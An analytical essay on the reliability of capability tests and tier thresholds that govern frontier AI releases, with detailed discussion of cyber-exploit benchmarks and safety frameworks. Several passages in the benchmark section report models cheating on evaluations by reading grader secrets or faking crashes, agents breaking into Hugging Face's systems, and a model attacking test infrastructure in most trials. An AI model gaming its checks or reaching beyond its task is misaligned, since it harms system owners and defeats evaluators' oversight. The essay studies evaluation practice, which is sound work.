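# How reliable are the capability tests that decide the release of frontier AI models?

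## What capability tiers decide, and what it means for their tests to be reliable

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sort them into capability tiers by the harm their abilities could enable. Each tier has a threshold, which is a written description of an ability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Before releasing a new model, the company tests whether the model has that ability. If the company concludes that it does, the model enters the tier, and precautions that were optional become required.

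Some of these precautions are drastic, such as delaying the release, stopping the training, or letting only vetted customers use the model. Short of that, the company can add safeguards, typically classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It can also tighten the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without the company's classifiers.

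*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, and eleven include security for the model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Tiers are common, but the consequences of entering one vary a good deal between companies.

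### The schemes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may deploy a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended systems, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance. The first model OpenAI placed in the Critical tier for cybersecurity was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

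The framework dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the 2025 version as the standard for classifying that model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of September, offers only early guidelines on the safety documentation that should precede further training, and OpenAI is still preparing a framework to codify them. The 2025 thresholds therefore appear to remain in force.

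Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new kind. The other two cover the automation of research and AI systems in a position to commit sabotage. CB-1 calls for classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and a set of security measures. CB-2 calls for protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet the stricter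 industry-wide standard alone. On paper, at least, its thresholds bind it less tightly than OpenAI's Critical tier binds OpenAI.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking, although hacking is where the company has restricted access most visibly. After a large increase in Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it instead to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. The company also runs an extensive suite of hacking tests. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) describes the pair as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. But Anthropic's policy has no written threshold for hacking with which an outsider could compare those results. Until it has one, one can ask whether the tests give stable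 scores, but not determine whether they put the model on the correct side of a threshold.

Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level" as a level at which a model, without precautions, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a model reaches it if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

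METR introduced the concept behind these schemes in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

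The thresholds have changed over time. Anthropic's policy is in its ninth version, and the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs a date, since the same model with the same test results could be below the threshold in one version and above it in another.

### Capability and residual risk

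A tier describes what a model can do with its safeguards off, which is different from the risk posed by the released product. The risk that remains after all precautions is usually called residual risk. Anthropic has committed to assessing it for each type of threat in regular risk reports.

One set of results shows how far the two can differ. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that require it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. It repeated the exercise under the safeguards for different customer groups. For ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For customers with "Defense Access", who investigate incidents and analyse malicious software, they blocked 46 attempts at some point,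 and the model completed the other four. For customers with "Red Team Access", whom Anthropic has approved to simulate attacks on systems they are authorised to test, they blocked no attempts, and the model completed 34.

The underlying model was the same throughout. Its capability is evidently closer to 34 out of 50 than to zero, and even 34 may be too low, since better tools or more attempts could raise the score. The zero describes the product that the public can buy, but it covers only the safeguards' performance on these particular prompts, and a determined attacker could write others.

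This difference explains why developers assign the tier on capability. They need to know what the model could do to decide which safeguards it requires, and those safeguards may fail or someone may steal the weights. It also explains how a company can release a very capable model widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Any capability tier the shared model reaches applies to both products, but the developer has to assess the residual risk of each one separately, based on its safeguards and users.

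### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about capability comes in three main forms. In an automated task, the model attempts a problem, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, and a program checks whether it succeeded. In an expert assessment, specialists examine the model's work and judge how much it would help a real attacker. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how often each group succeeds.

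Developers mix these forms, partly for speed. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI plans for automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and for slower "deeper dives" to check that the quick tests are still meaningful. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra, citing both internal evaluations and expert assessments.

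### Reliable, valid, consistent

A driving test helps define the terms. Suppose an examiner passes anyone who makes fifteen or fewer minor faults. A learner takes the test on Tuesday and again on Thursday, on an equivalent route and with no practice in between.

Reliability is the degree to which the two fault counts agree. Validity is the degree to which the count supports the claim people care about, that the learner will drive safely on ordinary roads for years to come. Decision consistency is the probability that the two tests lead to the same verdict. It differs from reliability because it depends on which side of the pass mark each score falls, not only on how close the scores are. A learner who makes 14 faults on Tuesday and 16 on Thursday has very similar scores but passes only the first test. Another learner, with 2 faults and then 9, has less stable scores but passes both times.

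If a learner has a probability *p* of passing on any one day, and the days are independent, then the two verdicts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is about 96% for a strong learner with *p* = 0.98 and 82% for one with *p* = 0.9. For a learner exactly on the borderline, with *p* = 0.5, it is 50%, so the first verdict doesn't help predict the second. Decision consistency therefore depends partly on the examinee. A capability test may give the same verdict on a long series of weak models, all far below the threshold, and still be close to chance for the first model that comes near it, which is the model for which the company needs the test.

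The remaining two terms describe wrong verdicts. A "positive" result means the test found the dangerous ability. A false negative is a model that has the ability but tests below the threshold, and a false positive is a model that lacks it but tests above. After a false negative, the company may release a dangerous model without the precautions it needs. The harm from a false positive is easier to overlook. It can keep a useful model from people who would do good with it, including cybersecurity defenders. Help Net Security reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners with restricted access to its Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026.

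A test can be highly reliable and still invalid. An examiner who runs every driving test in an empty car park may give each learner the same fault count on two different days, yet learn almost nothing about how any of them would drive on a motorway in the rain. In Anthropic's results for ordinary customers, all fifty attempts had the same outcome, which is as repeatable as a test can be. But someone who took those results as a measure of what Opus 5.5 can do would wrongly conclude that it has no ability to carry out a cyber operation, and repeating the test would produce the same false negative.

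Unreliable and invalid tests need different remedies. More attempts and more tasks will usually steady an unreliable score, but they won't correct an invalid one and will make it look more precise than it is. A valid test must also be reliable, because a score that varies at random cannot support a claim about anything. OpenAI makes something close to validity a condition of having tiers. It requires evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" in the areas where it sets High and Critical thresholds.

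Test scores alone do not settle most capability tiers in the way that the fault count settles a driving test. METR found that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other developers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination. The whole procedure, including the judgement of the people involved, therefore ought to be consistent, so that a second group of experts given the same results would choose the same tier.

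There is some reason to doubt that the tests are reliable. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger thezvi, who has reviewed many of these system cards, argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, mostly with good results. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what score would have changed the verdict. He rejected Anthropic's verdict on automated research, citing an estimate by METR that AI was already speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. He is one critic, and the estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability. Even so, Anthropic and an informed critic reached opposite verdicts on the same model from largely the same evidence.

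In another case from the same week, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automated AI research, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, according to a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count expected as well as observed acceleration. But repeating a test on Mythos 5.2, however carefully, could not have confirmed or refuted the later determination.

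## Wording a tier so that it can be tested

Vague wording can cause similar problems in any tier, not only the one for automated research. Two careful people who interpret a threshold differently can agree on every test result and still put the model in different tiers, and repeating the tests would not settle their disagreement.

### From a feared harm to a pass condition

A threshold starts as a fear that no one can test directly, for example that someone will use a model to sabotage a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members work towards something they can measure. They choose a threat actor and write down its skills, tools and resources. They then set out the attack path step by step, find the bottleneck, which is the step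 where the actor would fail without help, and look for a test of that step.

Suppose the actor is a small criminal group with plenty of money but nobody who can find new software flaws. It can manage or buy every step except the break-in, because the target's software is up to date and has no known holes. To get in, it needs a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. A tester can turn this bottleneck into a proxy task by giving the model a current copy of similar software on an isolated computer and asking for such an exploit. The model might pass if the exploit takes control of a fresh copy in four attempts out of five.

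If the model fails, the developer can run the chain backwards as an argument for release. A structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, is a safety case, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the variety that rests on a missing ability an inability argument. For hacking, it needs at least four claims:

1. The actor cannot do the bottleneck step alone or pay someone else to do it.
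2. Every serious attack path goes through that step.
3. The proxy task is no harder than the real step. (Failing a harder task would prove nothing.)
4. The testers drew out the best performance the model is capable of.

The second claim is easy to get wrong. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that developers concentrate on novel, spectacular attacks and may overlook ordinary ones that AI makes cheaper. They describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, harvested passwords and wrote the ransom notes. Nothing in their account required finding an unknown flaw, so a model could presumably fail every zero-day test and still help that attacker. A developer therefore needs a separate chain for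 each path it takes seriously.

### OpenAI's two Critical conditions

OpenAI puts a model in the Critical tier for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools and working "without human intervention", can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened" critical systems that are in real use, and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given "only a high level desired goal". Five expressions in these conditions can each reasonably be read in at least two ways.

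The meaning of "many" mattered for GPT-6 Astra. In expert-led assessments, OpenAI found that Astra could escape a hardened browser's sandbox, the enclosure that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and run commands on the host machine. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. One browser and one operating system are too few if "many" is a count, but they may be enough if it describes a whole class of systems, because a model that can break a couple of difficult examples can probably break plenty of others. OpenAI, which also had benchmark results, appears to have used the second reading.

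"Hardened" can mean that software is current and has its usual protections switched on, or that a skilled defender has gone further, for instance by removing unneeded functions and watching for intruders. When OpenAI ruled out the Critical tier for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used the milder reading, testing widely deployed, hardened software projects "in standard configurations". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that the capabilities observed in the company's tests did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may both be right about what they saw, but without a shared definition of "hardened", an outsider can't tell whether they disagree.

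"All severity levels" is more sensibly read as requiring that the model's abilities reach the most severe level. Read literally, it requires minor, moderate and critical exploits, so a model that produced only critical ones would not qualify, which can't be the intention. OpenAI seems to have used the more sensible reading for GPT-5.5, since it reported that the model had produced no working exploit of critical severity. The tier also needs to specify a severity scale. On the industry's standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's usually rates "high" rather than "critical", because the attacker must already have access to the machine. Astra's operating-system exploit might therefore count on one scale and not on another.

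A "novel" strategy could be one that uses a technique nobody has documented, or one that arranges known techniques in a new order to suit the target. Under the second reading, nearly every real intrusion is novel. OpenAI's examples are "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control" (the channels through which an attacker directs captured machines). These examples favour the first reading but don't settle the question, because every zero-day is new to the software's maintainers.

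The remaining phrase, "without human intervention", can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading is that nobody touches the process between the first instruction and the final check. The looser reading allows people to choose promising targets, restart failed runs or fix a broken tool, as long as the model does the hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) paraphrases it as "without a person guiding each step", which is closer to the looser reading. A run in which a person stepped in at two of twenty steps would satisfy the paraphrase but not the original.

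### A specification that two laboratories could share

One way to make the first condition testable is to replace each disputed word with a procedure. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Targets: both laboratories test the same ten products, which an outside body selects from five classes, such as browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers. Each product runs in its maker's standard configuration, with every security update available on the first day.
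2. Instruction: one written message names the product and the control the attacker wants. After that, nobody communicates with the model, repairs its tools or chooses among its ideas. Automatic checks may tell it whether an exploit worked.
3. Budget: both laboratories use the same tools, number of attempts and spending limit for each product.
4. Success: the exploit uses at least one flaw that the maker confirms it did not know about, gives full control of the machine, and works on four of five fresh copies.
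5. Verdict: the model meets the condition if it succeeds on at least five products from at least three classes.

To test the second condition, the laboratories could give the model a one-sentence goal, such as "copy the payroll records", in a cyber range (a simulated computer network) with defenders on duty. They could build the network after the model's training ended and keep its design secret, so that the model could not have learned a route through it. This requirement could replace a panel's judgement of whether the attack was novel. It tests something slightly different from novelty, but two laboratories can check it in the same way.

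On the results OpenAI published from its expert-led assessments, Astra would have at most two successes, short of the five required, though OpenAI did not report eight failures either. If the specification required two successes from two classes, Astra would probably qualify. The choice of number can therefore decide the tier, and that choice depends on how serious each of the two kinds of error is relative to the other. The specification does make the laboratories argue about the number before the test instead of about the meaning of "many" afterwards.

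If the ten products were made public long in advance, a developer could tune a model to do badly on them, or the products' makers could give them unusual attention. The outside body should therefore announce the products on the day the test begins and choose new ones each time by the same rules.

### The High wording

The High threshold is looser. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI gives two examples: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these examples with the word "including", so other ways of removing bottlenecks could also count.

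A High model would let attackers carry out many more attacks of familiar kinds, whereas a Critical one would create a threat with no ready precedent. A test for High therefore does not need zero-days. It could measure how many typical company networks, with updates a month late, one operator can break into in a week with and without the model. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 framework included a similar measure, suggesting that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. The 2025 version has no such figure, and Jackson and colleagues found no explanation for its removal.

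OpenAI "treated" GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards, which gets around the vagueness because it doesn't require proof that the model meets every part of the description. This works as long as the precautions are manageable. It would be much harder to accept at the Critical tier, where the consequences can include a halt to development.

### How precise the published thresholds are

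OpenAI's wording is not unusually vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Reviewers then checked the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

Thresholds fall under the study's section on risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17% and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. A framework that combined the best answer from any company on each criterion would have scored only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance, so a developer could not fix its thresholds simply by copying its rivals. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"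 without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues would prefer paired indicators, so that if a measure of risk reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding one.

These scores are limited because the researchers judged what the documents contain, not how good the commitments are. A company could therefore score well with a precise threshold that it had set far too high. The researchers also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. But the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, accepts much of the criticism of the policies' language. It acknowledges in its report that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning and that there is limited consensus on best practice in security.

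Some developers have used numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite Magic, which looks for a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta, which refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. However, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Whatever xAI's reasons for the change, the draft would have been harder to comply with than the final version.

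### Fixed and relative baselines

Magic's criterion of a tenfold fall in costs also needs a starting point, which could be the tools of a particular year or whatever attackers can get today.

OpenAI uses fixed baselines in two of its three areas. For biology, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and for AI research it is the output of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Its cyber thresholds have no date, so "existing bottlenecks" could mean those of 2021, which OpenAI mentions elsewhere as an example of a time before frontier AI, or those that remain on the day of the test. Amazon's baseline is explicitly relative, since Jackson and colleagues report that its threshold counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

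The objection to relative baselines is that they let the threshold drift upwards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI decided in advance that a jump of 30 percentage points over GPT-5.4 on a set of biochemistry questions would call for further investigation. The actual gain was about one point. But three successive models could each gain 25 points, taking the score from 20% to 95%, without triggering the rule. This is only one of several tests, and OpenAI does not set the tier with it, but if a tier worked this way, models could become very dangerous in small steps. Competition makes the problem worse because each company's release can raise the baseline for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), from November 2026, also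 has a zero point that moves, so the same jailbreak's rating can change.

Supporters of relative baselines reply that a release decision should concern only marginal risk, meaning harm that would happen only if the model were released. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding this one protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. Once every new model far exceeds the tools of 2021, the comparison no longer separates one model from another, and researchers would struggle to find trial participants who could work as if it were still 2021.

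I think the reply is right about release and wrong about tiers.

A tier also determines how well a company protects the model's weights and what it may do during development, and a competitor's release does not settle either matter. A rival's model with strong safeguards is also "available" to the public without being available to an attacker. A developer can instead keep the tier's baseline fixed and consider marginal risk separately when it chooses safeguards. OpenAI has left itself room to do this. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a change could still be a mistake, but outsiders could at least see that the requirements had changed while the model's ability had not.

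Even with a fixed date, "hardened" software improves as defenders repair it, so the same model may succeed against this year's browser and fail against next year's. A laboratory should therefore report which versions it attacked along with its results.

### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues want to use Bayesian networks to replace yes-or-no thresholds with estimates of risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. To build one, researchers break a threshold into measurable parts, such as the quality of the malicious code a model writes, and define each part's possible states. They draw arrows between the parts, then fill in the probabilities from tests, past attacks and expert opinion. When they add new evidence, the network updates every connected estimate.

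A toy example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can build exploits for hardened systems. If it can, they put the chance of a severe attack in the year after release at 10%, and if it can't, at 2%. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Now the model passes a test that capable models pass 80% of the time and incapable ones 10% of the time. The probability that it is capable rises to

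0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%,

and the risk of a severe attack rises to about 8.2%. If the developer had set its limit at 5%, the test result would have taken the model over it.

The weight given to an expert's estimate works like a number of imaginary observations. An estimate of 30% with a weight of ten counts as three successes in ten cases. If five of the next ten real cases succeed, the combined estimate is eight out of twenty, or 40%.

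Someone using this method still has to define "can build exploits for hardened systems", and the specification above would be as necessary for a network as for a yes-or-no threshold. Jackson and colleagues also do not propose a definitive limit on risk. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or access, which is common enough to provide a good deal of data. Zero-day attacks on critical systems are much rarer, so estimates of their risk would depend mostly on expert guesses. The more realistic benefit is that two laboratories that disagree could find out where. If one put the chance of a severe attack at 10% and the other at 3%, they could argue about those estimates, which is more useful than arguing about the word "meaningful".

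A network can also represent the two baselines separately. In the example, the risk with the release is 8.2%. Without it, the risk is 2% if nothing else offers attackers the same help, so the marginal risk is 6.2 percentage points. Suppose another company then publishes a similar model that anyone can download, and the risk without the release rises to 7%. If the risk with the release stays at 8.2%, the marginal risk falls to 1.2 points, although people are no safer than before.

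## Testing a model's ability to attack computer systems

A test that met the specification above would be expensive to run on every new model. Most hacking tests are cheaper because the testers do part of the attacker's work in advance. They may plant a flaw in the target, point out a real one, or start the model inside a network that it would otherwise have to break into. These tests don't measure whether the model could do that part itself, which matters a good deal when someone uses the score to place the model in a tier.

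| Kind of test | What the testers supply | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A small system with a planted flaw | Retrieving a hidden string |
| Exploit-development benchmark | A known flaw in real software, with its fix | Taking control of the program |
| Cyber range | A starting position in a simulated network, often with a planted route | Reaching a protected machine or secret |
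| Live software | Current products and a goal | Meeting the goal by any route |

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a string of characters in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model proves that it has broken in by producing the string. A program can check the answer instantly, so testers can run many tasks on each new model. But the tasks are artificial in ways that help the model. The task format reveals that there is a flaw to find, the system is usually small enough to search thoroughly, and a few steps are often enough. A high score shows that a model can use individual techniques well, but not that it can choose among them during a long attack or recover when one fails.

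Irregular's Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks of similar scope, have become too easy for the strongest models in two of their three areas. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%. The third area is evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection. The two models averaged 52% and 51% there.

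### Exploiting a known flaw

An exploit-development benchmark starts from a known flaw in real software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code on web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack that uses any one of these flaws. The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It must write a program that uses the flaw to take control of the unpatched engine with its normal defences on.

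Lee and Brumley mainly criticize other benchmarks for reducing this work to a single pass or fail. In CyberGym, which covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, the model mainly has to make the program crash, but an attacker needs to do much more. ExploitBench scores 16 separate capabilities in five levels. For three of the nine models tested, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

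| Level | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controls memory inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaches memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the scoring had stopped at triggering the flaw, Mythos Preview would have led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, which looks like a moderate improvement. At the last level it led by 18 to 0. A developer that counted only crashes would have missed most of the difference between the two models, and one that counted only complete exploits could not have seen how close GPT-5.5 was to its first. (It did produce one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software.)

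A program does all the grading. For example, to test whether an exploit can read protected memory, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It runs each check three times with fresh values, and the exploit has to pass all three. This prevents a memorised address or a lucky guess from earning credit, but it also fails a real exploit that works in only two of the three runs.

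Lee and Brumley also blocked two ways of cheating that they found in early versions: reading the grader's secrets from the disk and faking a crash. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. A model that gets its answer this way has shown real hacking ability, but its score no longer measures the ability the designers meant to test.

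Even an honest success on ExploitBench covers only part of an attack. The patch shows the model where to look, so the test leaves out the search for a flaw. The test also runs the engine on its own, so the model doesn't have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. Because every flaw already has a fix, a successful exploit threatens only people who haven't installed the fix. There may be many such people, but the ability to attack them is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold, which requires zero-days.

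### Contamination and the replacement set

Three and a half months after Lee and Brumley's paper, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The company was concerned about contamination, the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data. The patches, Lee and Brumley's test files, and the transcripts of the publicly available models' attempts were all public. Those transcripts contain hardly any complete exploits, so a human researcher's published account of how to exploit one of the flaws would be a greater worry. Contamination makes a score less valid but not less reliable, since the model will remember the same answers each time.

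OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 newer high-severity V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026. It reported that Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, puts Astra's score on the new set at 39.0%.

Memory may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, or V8's defences may have improved. The two percentages may also measure different things. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the lower figure cannot be the share of flaws solved, and is probably an average over repeated attempts. Lee and Brumley count a flaw as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. By that rule, a model with a 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on each attempt would solve about 77% of them (1 − 0.61³). If OpenAI used a similar rule for the 100%, the difference in counting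 could explain more than half of the fall.

Testing an older model on both sets may not be enough to isolate contamination. The model would have to be trained before any of the flaws became public. If it also scored lower on the newer set, that set must be harder. But the flaws Lee and Brumley used go back as far as 2024, and a model trained before then would probably be too weak to exploit any of them.

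OpenAI's strongest evidence against memorisation is that Astra discovered two zero-days during the evaluation and used them as part of an exploit chain. It could hardly have memorised flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. The evaluation was not meant to test whether Astra could find new flaws, and it supplied known ones to make the task easier.

The replacement set will age in the same way, because its flaws are now public too. Lee and Brumley wrote a script that generates a new test environment from a flaw's identification number, so the problems can be replaced fairly quickly. But frequent replacement makes scores harder to compare over time, since a later model might do worse only because it faced harder flaws. OpenAI avoided this by giving the new set to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tests each new model and the previous one on the same set can at least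 say whether the new model is better, even if the absolute score has little meaning.

### Live software with no planted flaw

A test on current products removes most of the help. In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the model real, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that it can verify, with no planted flaw and no intended route. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty:

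| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included finding a flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands with the database's privileges. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found how an application permitted only to read text messages could change or delete them. It also ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox, so even a test on live software may be run with some of the target's defences removed.

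Failures are harder to interpret when a model is tested on live software than on software with a planted flaw. Testers who plant a flaw know that the task has a solution, but nobody knows whether a given device contains a flaw that would meet the objective. Some of the 140 challenges that Astra failed may therefore have no solution. Outsiders also can't fully check the successes, because Irregular withholds the technical details while the makers may still be fixing their products.

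### Reading a capability level off a difficulty curve

Success on FrontierCyber did not fall in the order that Irregular had predicted. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. This matters because Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from 2025, proposes a way of converting success rates into a single capability level, and the method relies on difficulty:

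1. Group the tasks by difficulty, have the model attempt each one several times, and calculate its success rate at each level.
2. Plot the rates against difficulty. The curve typically starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero, without rising on the way.
3. Choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and take the difficulty at which the curve crosses it as the model's capability level.

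With a cutoff of 10%, the method places both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol between Hard and Elite on FrontierCyber, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. Astra succeeded on 39% of Hard challenges and Sol on 17%, and neither solved any Elite ones. Drawing straight lines between the success rates at each level would put Astra somewhat closer to Elite than Sol, but this assumes that the difficulty levels are evenly spaced.

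A higher cutoff would separate the models. At 50%, Astra's level is between Easy and Medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol is below the bottom of the scale. But at 35%, Astra's curve falls below the cutoff at Medium, rises above it at Hard and falls below it again at Elite, which gives the model two different levels. Any cutoff between 30% and 39% has this problem. The person who chooses the cutoff can therefore move Astra most of the way along the scale without changing any test results.

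The score of zero at Elite is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges without exceeding 17% at any level. Roughly 200 of the 226 challenges must therefore be below Elite, which leaves at most about thirty Elite challenges. If there are only fifteen, a model with a 10% chance of solving each would still fail all of them about 20% of the time, so a zero would be weak evidence that the model's true rate is below the 10% line.

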